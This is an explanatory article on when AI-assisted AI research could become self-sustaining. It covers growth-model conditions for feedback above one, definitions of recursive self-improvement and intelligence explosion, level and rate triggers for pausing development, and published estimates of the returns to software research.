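# At what capability level does AI research feedback become self-sustaining?

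## What does it mean for AI research feedback to sustain itself?

AI research feedback is the process by which AI systems help people build better AI systems, which then help build better ones. AI companies have worked this way for several years, and their own AI models do a growing share of the research. Economists and AI researchers now ask whether the process could become self-sustaining, so that AI progress would speed up even if nobody added chips or staff. They study this question with models from economic growth theory, which contain a threshold. Above the threshold, each improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement, while below it the effect of each improvement fades from one round to the next and progress slows unless people keep adding resources. Some proposals would pause or slow AI development when AI reaches this threshold, so carrying them out requires someone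 to determine where it lies.

### How AI output returns as research input

Much of the work of building an AI model is ordinary technical labour, such as writing code, running experiments and finding out why a training run crashed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the codebase of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company also tests each new Claude release by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Faster training code in turn helps AI research, because it lets a company try more ideas in the same week.

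The same thing happens when people and AI work together. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave participants eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) and randomly assigned each one an older or newer version of Claude. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using the newer version needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older one achieved in eight. This was a pilot on a single task that could be scored by how fast the script ran, and a lot of research is harder to score.

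Better software also lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. If engineers halve the computing power needed to run a model, chips that ran 10,000 copies can now run 20,000, doubling the company's AI workforce. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, models the amount of AI labour as the stock of chips times the efficiency of the software.

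More copies of an AI system help only with work the system can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) illustrates this with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Simple growth models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. AI therefore has to become cheaper to run and learn to do more kinds of task at the same time. If it only becomes cheaper to run, the tasks that still need a human limit the pace of research. If it only learns to do more kinds of task, the company has to spread the same chips over more work, and the number of automated researchers does not grow.

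### Why the gains can run down

But nobody can find the same idea twice, and AI researchers have already taken some of the easy gains. They removed duplicate text from the web pages used to train models, and they corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Tadepalli cites both as improvements that are now used up, so the next gain of the same size takes more work. Some kinds of improvement also have a ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if code runs at 50 percent of its maximum possible efficiency, that efficiency can double only once. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort, and there is no obvious reason for AI to be exempt.

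Suppose that AI does all the research at a hypothetical company with a fixed stock of chips, and that the last doubling of software efficiency took twelve months. Each doubling gives the company twice as much AI labour. If each doubling also takes three times as much work as the one before, the next will take 18 months and the one after that 27, so progress slows even though the software keeps improving. If each takes only one and a half times as much work, the next will take nine months and the one after that less than seven. If each takes exactly twice as much work, efficiency will double every twelve months for as long as the pattern holds.

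Growth models represent feedback strength as one number, the amount research adds to software multiplied by the amount better software adds to research. When this number is above one, progress accelerates without outside help.

### Four claims that share a vocabulary

Much of the public argument goes wrong because people use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Two METR researchers looked into the usage and found that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, some only to fully autonomous research, and others to growth faster than exponential. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about how Anthropic works and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Cunningham and colleagues stopped using the phrase as a technical term and made a table of definitions. The table below follows theirs, with small changes of wording.

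| Term | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | What a system puts out today comes back as its input tomorrow | Whether the effect grows or fades |
| Full automation of AI research | AI can do every research task that human researchers at an AI company do | Whether the company lets it, and whether progress then speeds up |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips | How fast it goes and how long it lasts |
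| Growth to infinity in finite time | AI capability passes every finite level before some fixed date | Whether anything physical could follow the equation that far |

Most technologies arguably have some feedback in the weak sense. In AI, it predates today's chatbots. In 2016, researchers were already using AI to find better methods for training neural networks.

Full automation is a claim about what AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues call their version "R&D automatability", which also requires AI to make improvements at least equal to those human researchers would make for the same money. A company with such AI might still employ people because new tools spread slowly or a regulator requires it. Anthropic sets a similar threshold for "recursive self-improvement", which it describes as a system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously.

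Full automation doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate, and progress can accelerate without it. The imaginary company above had automated everything, but in one of its futures progress slowed, with doublings taking 12, 18 and then 27 months. In Tadepalli's model, a small share of AI research always needs a person. Progress can still accelerate on a fixed stock of chips if that share shrinks fast enough and the compute needed to run the software falls fast enough.

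Acceleration in AI research is self-sustaining if progress would still speed up after outside inputs, such as chips and staff, stopped growing. AI has advanced quickly for years, but companies were also buying more chips and hiring more people, so that progress is compatible with a feedback strength well below one. Self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better algorithms and data on a fixed stock of chips is usually called a software intelligence explosion. The acceleration need not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process that it is good at and then stalls on the rest.

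AI research feedback can become self-sustaining without capability growing to infinity, the claim that most makes the subject sound absurd. Many papers conflate the two because the simplest growth equations reach infinity whenever acceleration is sustained. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this result depends heavily on the choice of equation. Building and testing a new system takes time. If each round takes at least some minimum time, however short, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, so capability stays finite no matter how large each step is. Growth can then be faster than any exponential and still never reach infinity. The essay also expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, as the equations would stop fitting first.

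Even specialists have not settled on a vocabulary. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reserved "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Six weeks later, Tadepalli used "software-driven intelligence explosion" to mean self-sustaining acceleration.

### Good's inference and the step it skips

The idea goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it "could design even better machines". Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

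Good's conclusion does not follow "unquestionably" from his premise that a machine can build a better one, because the premise doesn't specify how much better the new machine is or how long the work takes. Suppose the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third 5 percent better than the second, the fourth 2.5 percent better than the third, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. An explosion also requires the gains from each round to outpace the rising difficulty of the next. Cunningham and colleagues use Good's sentence as their example of treating full automation as sufficient, and they say the inference can fail if ideas become harder to find or some scarce input blocks the loop.

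Later work treats Good's conclusion as a hypothesis. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from systems that could run the entire process of AI development. It reports that some analysts see such systems as a critical threshold, then examines whether a runaway loop would follow.

### Level triggers and rate triggers

People who worry about such a loop want to decide in advance when to act. One kind of rule, a level trigger, requires action once AI reaches a stated capability or degree of automation. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, proposed a way to choose such levels, which it called "tripwire capabilities". These are abilities that could pose serious catastrophic risks and would therefore call for strong and possibly costly countermeasures. It also observed that most tripwires until then had come from AI companies,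 with little explanation of how the companies chose them.

A rate trigger requires action once AI progress reaches a stated speed. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) describes both a rate trigger and a level trigger. Under the rate trigger, a company would pause if it made three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020 to 2023 pace, in 18 months or less and AI was a plausible cause. Under the level trigger, it would pause if AI could do many AI research tasks by itself. Forethought suggests a set of ten tasks, with five as a possible pass mark. In both cases, the company could continue if it already had strict safeguards. Forethought wanted the level trigger as a backstop because measuring speed gives little warning if progress accelerates suddenly.

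For anyone who prefers a level trigger, a feedback strength of one looks like the natural place to put it. Most other levels are a matter of judgement, because nothing in particular changes between five tasks out of ten and six, whereas the behaviour of the whole process changes at a feedback strength of one. When the supply of chips and money stops growing, progress slows if feedback strength is below one but not if it is above one. Whoever controls that supply therefore also controls the long-run pace as long as feedback strength stays below one.

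According to Forethought, companies that depend on new chips have to wait for them, which slows racing. These companies can see roughly how many chips a rival owns, so they can rule out that the rival is secretly far ahead. Rapid progress through software alone would also remove both the delay and this assurance. A government that meant to intervene would find it easier to do so before that progress began.

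### No instrument reads the crossing

The crossing level is the level of AI capability or automation at which feedback strength reaches one. It is hard to use as a trigger because feedback strength is a quantity inside a growth model. Researchers calculate it from other quantities, such as the returns to past research and the response of research effort to better AI, and Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence on the second. No test that a company could run on a new model measures feedback strength directly. Existing tests cover parts of the loop, such as whether an AI can write training code or reproduce a published result. Burtsev (2026) observes in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that they do not measure how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research.

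Burtsev goes further and argues that feedback need not become self-sustaining at any particular level of capability. Part of the reason is that feedback is a property of a whole research organisation, whose people, chips and procedures limit how much a better model can contribute. A company that checks and adopts AI-written work quickly could be past the threshold while another, with the same model but a long queue for human review, is not. If that is right, a single capability threshold for the whole industry is at best an approximation.

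Regulators would still need to define a level trigger using something measurable, and two general measures of AI capability recur in the literature. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, giving a model more credit for doing well on harder tests. The units are a convention. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150.

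METR introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the metric measures the difficulty of tasks the AI can manage, not how long it can run unattended, and that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

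Neither measure captures how much a better AI model speeds up a company's research. Calculating a crossing level in ECI points or hours requires a growth model, and any uncertainty in that model's parameters carries over to the result.

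## What condition must hold for feedback to pass one?

Most growth models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles I. Jones published in 1995 to describe how a whole economy produces new ideas. In AI research, the equation describes how fast software improves. The condition for feedback strength to exceed one follows from it in a few lines of algebra.

### The Jones law

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a company gets out of each chip. Let R stand for research effort, meaning all the research work that people and AI systems do at a given moment. The Jones law is then:

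rate of improvement in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects duplicated effort. When a company doubles its research staff, some teams repeat each other's experiments and everyone spends more time coordinating, so the pace of discovery usually increases by less than a factor of two. Doubling the effort doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41 percent if λ is 0.5.

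The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 1, each time software efficiency doubles, the same research effort produces half the previous growth rate. If β is 0.5, it produces about 71 percent of the previous rate.

When β is above zero, a fixed amount of research effort produces slower and slower growth. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Jones explained that economies kept growing because better technology supported a larger population, which included more researchers. The link between better technology and more research is more direct in AI, because better software does some of the research itself.

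### What the returns parameter measures

The ratio of the two exponents is the returns parameter, r = λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. In an example from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the returns are 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

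To see why the ratio has this meaning, suppose a company's research effort, R, doubles every year while its software, A, improves at a steady rate. The rate stays steady only if the extra effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty, which requires A to grow λ/β times as fast as R. Cumulative input also doubles every year, so each doubling of input comes with r = λ/β doublings of software.

The input is cumulative because today's software builds on all the work that came before it. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines input so that 200 people working for a year supply twice as much as 100 people do in the same time.

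Whether r exceeds one depends on both exponents. A field with a lot of duplicated effort (λ = 0.5) can still have an r of 1.25 if ideas become harder to find only slowly (β = 0.4), while a field with no duplication (λ = 1) has an r of only 0.8 if β is 1.25.

### Closing the loop

So far R could be anything. Now suppose that research effort depends on the software, growing in proportion to A^a. The exponent a is the research response: when software improves by 1 percent, research effort rises by a percent, with chips and human staff held fixed. Putting A^a in place of R gives:

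growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λa−β)

The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if λa is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition:

r × a > 1

A 1 percent improvement in software raises research effort by *a* percent, which raises the growth rate by λ*a* percent. The same improvement uses up ideas, which lowers the growth rate by β percent. If λ*a* is greater than β, progress accelerates with no outside help. If they are equal, software grows exponentially at a constant rate.

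The constant δ has dropped out, because it affects how fast software improves but not whether the pace is rising or falling.

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, a equals 1, because doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour. The condition becomes r > 1, which is how Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* states it. This assumes that research needs only thinking. If it also needs experiments, and better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute they use, research effort rises by less than 1 percent for each 1 percent improvement in software. Epoch AI accepts that the simple model would then overstate the case for acceleration.

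The condition also defines the crossing level more exactly, as the level of AI at which a reaches 1/r. If r is 2, feedback passes one once a exceeds 0.5, which could happen while people still do part of the research. If r is 1.4, a must exceed about 0.71. If r is 0.7, a must exceed about 1.43, so even full automation on fixed chips would not be enough. Finding the crossing level therefore requires estimating r, which the next section covers, and working out how a rises as AI does more of the research.

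### Choosing the units

Davidson and colleagues measure gains in efficiency and capability on one scale. They count any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running the AI twice as efficiently would.

The values of r and a depend on how software is measured. Measuring it by the square of its efficiency, for example, would double r and halve a, leaving their product unchanged. An r of 1.4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how software was measured. Epoch AI bases some of its estimates of r on how much computing power a system needs for training, or how much experience it needs to learn a task, and cautions that 1 is not exactly the right threshold for these estimates.

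Cunningham and colleagues arrive at the same condition by a longer route. In their model, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI then adds to research effort. Three terms have to multiply to more than one:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1

Under the Jones law, feedback passes one when the return to research, r, multiplied by a exceeds one. Here a is the product of two responses, that of AI capability to better software and that of research effort to more capable AI. For example, if 1 percent better software makes AI 2 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capable AI raises research effort by 0.3 percent, then a is 0.6 and r would have to exceed about 1.67. The two responses depend on the scale used to measure capability, but their product does not.

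The longer version is more practical because it doesn't require knowing the full formula for how people, AI systems and chips combine to produce research. It requires measuring only how much research effort responds to better AI at the current capability level, though the measurement applies just to that level.

Cunningham and colleagues also assume that all research inputs combine into a single quantity and that research gets harder in the same way for all of them. This lets them predict what AI researchers will achieve from the record of human researchers. If AI systems exhaust the kinds of ideas they are good at faster than people did, the historical value of r will be too high for AI research.

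All of this concerns software on a fixed stock of chips, but better AI also earns money, which buys more chips and data. When Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops, the test is whether the sum of several terms, including the software loop, exceeds one. Davidson and colleagues similarly sum separate values of r for software, chip technology and chip production. AI progress as a whole could therefore become self-sustaining while the software loop is still below one. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly and leave them out of their main estimate.

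### How fast the pace changes

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips (a = 1), no effort is duplicated (λ = 1), and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. Each doubling then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1−1/r). The table shows the result for three values of r.

| r | Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
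|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times as much | 12, 16, 22, 29 | 53 years |
| 1.0 | 2 times as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.4 | 1.6 times as much | 12, 9.8, 8.1, 6.6 | 4.8 years |

Progress speeds up in the last row because the company's AI labour doubles each time while the work needed grows by less.

Tadepalli derives an equivalent rule in terms of research done instead of software gained. After adjusting for duplication, each 1 percent increase in cumulative research changes the growth rate by a percentage equal to the feedback strength minus one. At a feedback strength of 1.4, the growth rate rises by 0.4 percent, and at 0.7 it falls by 0.3 percent.

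Duplicated effort makes these changes smaller but does not move the threshold. If λ were 0.5 and r were still 1.4, the first three doublings would take about 12, 10.9 and 9.8 months.

Human population growth is a much slower example of the same pattern. According to Davidson and colleagues, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Each doubling added twice as many people as the one before, but the larger population also produced more ideas about how to grow food.

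Davidson and colleagues expect any such acceleration to end, because r falls below one as a technology approaches its physical limits. The table holds r constant, so its later figures are less reliable than its earlier ones.

### Each round of improvement takes time

With an r of 1.4, each doubling takes about 82 percent as long as the one before. These times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 67 months, and software efficiency would pass every finite level by then. Under the Jones law, any constant feedback strength above one leads to infinite efficiency at a finite date. The same is true in Tadepalli's model, where self-sustaining acceleration and growth to infinity require the same conditions.

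Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, objected to this inference in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). The Jones law treats feedback as continuous, as if every small gain in software sped up research immediately, but real feedback comes in rounds. Ord calls the length of each round the "generation time".

Ord proves that growth reaches infinity by some date only if the gains have no ceiling and the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total. Rounds of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on add up to one year. Rounds of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to be finite.

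The size of the gains matters little. Capability can reach infinity even if each gain is smaller than the last, as long as the total has no ceiling and the rounds shorten fast enough.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that would meet both requirements. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI doing the work. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so the series ends after four years.

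Ord thinks real rounds are very unlikely to shrink like this. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and designing better pretraining (the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of data) takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so the gains from rewriting it would probably run out quickly.

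### What this changes for a trigger

Ord's objection does not change the threshold. If every round takes the same time, growth is still faster than exponential whenever the gain per round rises more than in proportion to A, and under the Jones law that again means r × a > 1. Above the threshold, progress still accelerates, but it no longer has to reach infinity on any date, so counting back from the date at which an equation reaches infinity is not a sound way to set a trigger.

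The continuous equation can also be a reasonable guide for a long time. Suppose a new AI model takes at least three months to build. With an r of 1.4, each of the first seven doublings takes longer than that. Together they take about 50 months and make the software 128 times as efficient as at the start. Most of the acceleration that a government would care about could happen before the predictions of the two kinds of model differed much.

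Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the exponent on A in the Jones law when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Both Ord's r and the returns parameter exceed one exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values differ away from that threshold. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the returns parameter is 2 and Ord's r is 1.25.

Rate triggers need more care, because we can't tell from doubling times what causes an acceleration. Suppose every round takes six months, and successive rounds multiply software efficiency by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from six months to three, then to one and a half, even though the rounds don't get shorter.

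If instead each round adds the same percentage but the rounds get shorter, doubling times also fall, but only until the rounds can't get any shorter. Growth then settles into a fast exponential. Ord finds this course quite plausible, with a plateau at the end, and suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

Whether progress counts as accelerating can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have risen exponentially. Both descriptions are correct because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Any rule that requires action when progress accelerates has to state which scale it uses.

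Ord also warns that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out growth to infinity without strong assumptions about the equation. Whether growth goes to infinity depends on every later round of feedback, and slow growth at one stage can give way to much faster growth at another. A level trigger at a feedback strength of one doesn't require forecasting those rounds, since it depends only on whether progress would accelerate now. But crossing that level is weaker grounds for expecting a runaway, because the acceleration might soon stall.

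Measurement errors matter most close to the threshold. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 13 months when r is 0.9 and about 11 when r is 1.1. Ord describes existing measurements of AI capability as rough and noisy, and expects them to be a poor guide to what happens next if feedback strength is near one.

Staying below the threshold also doesn't make the pace safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stopped rising, a decade of human-only progress would take a year. That could happen without feedback strength ever exceeding one, and a trigger set at that level would then never require anyone to act.

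## How large are the measured returns to AI software research?

Published estimates of the returns parameter, r, run from about 0.8 to about 4. At the low end, feedback strength would stay below one even with full automation on a fixed stock of chips. At the high end, a research response of 0.25 would bring feedback strength to one, and it could pass one while people still do much of the research.

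Nearly every estimate uses historical data on some kind of software. Researchers measure how fast the software improved and how fast the research effort behind it grew, then estimate the value of r that best fits both rates.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest method estimates r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency doubles every year and research input doubles every two years, r is 2.

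The ratio equals r only if software efficiency, A, has been improving at a steady rate. Otherwise the Jones law also implies a change in that rate, which over a year is roughly:

percentage change in the growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of R − β × growth rate of A

The simple ratio understates the true r if progress was speeding up over the period, because the left side is then positive, and overstates it if progress was slowing down. Cunningham and colleagues accept the ratio as a reasonable benchmark for the past, because algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth, but they don't expect it to hold if AI starts to speed up its own development. Research input may already be growing much faster than it used to. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

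*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) examines productivity in the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that the 67 years of data were only about as useful as three years for telling λ and β apart. The data could not even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers had no effect.

### Computer chess

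The development of chess programs is much better recorded than that of most software. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate the gain in playing strength from each new version. They converted these gains into savings in computing time, counting about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests run per day on Fishtest, the shared platform where developers try out proposed changes.

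Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, so the simple ratio gives an r of about 2.4. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency, so they could fit the full Jones law instead. They added random variation that allowed for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network. The best fit had a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, for an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15.

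The simple ratio was therefore almost three times too high. This is because, with the fitted exponents and those growth rates, the equation above implies that the pace of improvement would have been falling by about 17 percent a year rather than holding steady.

An r of 0.83 is only a little more than one standard error below one, so the true value could be above or below one. Epoch AI, which published the research, still gives the chess result more weight than its estimates for other fields because the data are better. Developers may run more tests when progress looks promising, in which case progress would be a cause of testing as well as a result of it. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this. Stockfish is also very different from a language model, and most of its methods don't come from deep learning.

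### Fields with a single growth rate

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. Training efficiency in computer vision doubled every 9 months. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the amount of experience needed to learn a task halved every 11 months. SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, doubled in efficiency every two years. Efficiency in linear programming, a way to find the best plan under fixed constraints, took more than six years to double. They measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on each subject.

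One growth rate is too little data to fit the Jones law, so the estimate uses Bayesian statistics. It starts with a deliberately vague assumption about r, with a median of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.03 to 37.5, and updates it on the single data point. For vision, this narrowed the range to 0.82 to 2.42, with a median of 1.44.

The medians for all four fields are above one, but only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above one, and the SAT data are weak. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers comes from combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a paper's finding that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. One data point per field is also too few to check whether the Jones law fits.

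Software research still looks more productive than research in general. Erdil and colleagues estimate r at about 0.25 for the whole US economy. Returns to computer hardware research have been higher than both. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite earlier estimates of r of about 7 for hardware over its history and 5 for graphics chips, though they think both may be too high.

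### Forethought's adjustments

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to the vision estimate, which they round to 1.4, because they consider vision closer to the leading edge of AI than the other fields. They add a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds, an r of about 4, but warn readers not to rely on it. They base it on the median algorithm for large problems, which became 28 percent more efficient each year while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent.

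They then argue that the raw figures are too low for two reasons. First, training efficiency leaves out faster ways of running a model and post-training, the improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds. These gains multiply with better training, so Eth and Davidson would raise r by up to a factor of two. Second, better software lets AI do things it couldn't do before, which measures of efficiency only partly capture. For this they would raise r by up to another factor of two. Both adjustments in full would raise r from 1.4 to 5.6. Their best guess is about 1 to 4.

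The evidence for these factors is thin. The first relies partly on Anthropic's informal estimate, given without reasoning, that post-training was worth a threefold increase in training compute each year. The second is a judgement about how much new abilities matter.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, starts from the same 1.4 but also makes downward adjustments.

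| Adjustment | Reason | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers can no longer collect the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
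| Subtract 0.5 | By 2030, software is closer to its limits | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition took to double. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months, while OpenAI found 16 months by tracking the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance. For the last step, Davidson and Houlden assume that software can become about ten billion times more efficient before it reaches its limits, and that r falls evenly to zero along the way.

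Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of the median of 1.2. They put the chance of a value above one at about 60 percent. Small changes to the steps would move the median below one or well above it. For example, the factor of 2 for capability is a compromise between estimates of about 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would give a median of about 1.0, and using 2.5 would give about 1.5.

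Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 is also not directly comparable with the others, because it estimates feedback strength, r × a, once AI does all the research. They assume that half of software progress comes from thinking and half from compute for experiments, so their figure is half the r of 2.4 implied by their underlying assumptions (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25).

### Estimates for language models

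In November 2025 Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models, the kind of AI most likely to automate research, which none of the estimates above covered. They did this in two ways. The first was the Bayesian method, with the number of published papers on language processing as the research input, and it gave 1.89, with a 90 percent range of 1.07 to 3.21. The same method gave 1.26 for computer vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09, and a central value above one for reinforcement learning.

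Their second method used the simple ratio and looked inside one company. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7 times a year and its staff about 2.3 times. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, and took training efficiency to be growing about three times a year. In continuous growth rates, that makes:

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

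Language models therefore have an r of 1.89 if the research input is papers, or 0.96 if it is a company's staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues use a method similar to the second. They assume that efficiency, staff and chips have all been tripling each year, which makes r exactly 1. Tadepalli's estimate, 1.07, is also close to the threshold.

The table below lists the main estimates. The ranges from Erdil and colleagues and from Ho and Whitfill are 90 percent intervals, except for chess.

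| Source | Software | Research input | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engine, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
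| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | Algorithms of all kinds | US programmers and graduates | About 4 | None |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | Adjusted from the figures above | None | About 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software after full automation | Adjusted from computer vision | 1.2 (for r × a) | 0.4 to 3.6 |
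| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | About 0.96 | None |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Staff and chips | 1 | None |

### How fast is efficiency growing?

Both estimates near one for language models assume that training efficiency triples each year, so developers need a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. Other estimates of this rate vary widely, and the r calculated from the simple ratio varies with them. If research input triples each year, the ratio gives an r of 0.37 when efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 a year and 2.1 when it grows by a factor of 10.

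Those two rates are the lowest and highest that Cunningham and colleagues list. The lower one applies to small models and comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which found that most efficiency gains depend on training at large scale. The higher one is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho gives an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times a year and says the guess might change from one day to the next.

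The estimates disagree partly because they cover different things. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which used models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pretraining. Ho's newer guess also includes post-training, which has become much more important since then, but companies publish little about how much compute they spend on it.

The data are also poor. To estimate the rate, researchers need each model's release date, capability and training compute. Companies often keep training compute secret, and capability is hard to track over many years because models soon score near the maximum on any one benchmark.

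One common method picks a level of capability and tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. Because there are so few models, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would grow by a factor of more than 200 million in a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied a version of this method to models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that efficiency grew by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

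MIRI's figure describes how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Matching a capability can be much easier than reaching it first, because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3 percent of its training compute. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train BERT, although DistilBERT could not have been made without it.

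The other common method fits a statistical model to all the data at once, so the result depends on the model's assumptions. Ho admits assuming in an earlier paper that every company had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Whitfill argues that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

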